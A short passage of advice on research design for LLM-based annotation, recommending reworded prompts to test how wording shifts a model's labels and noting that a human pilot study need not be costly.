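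She should include some rewordings that mean the same thing, to see how much wording alone changes the model's labels. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings.

The human pilot needn't be expensive. Li and colleagues paid £2,400 for their whole human study, which covered ten versions of the instructions for each of two tasks, and the forum has only two versions to compare.
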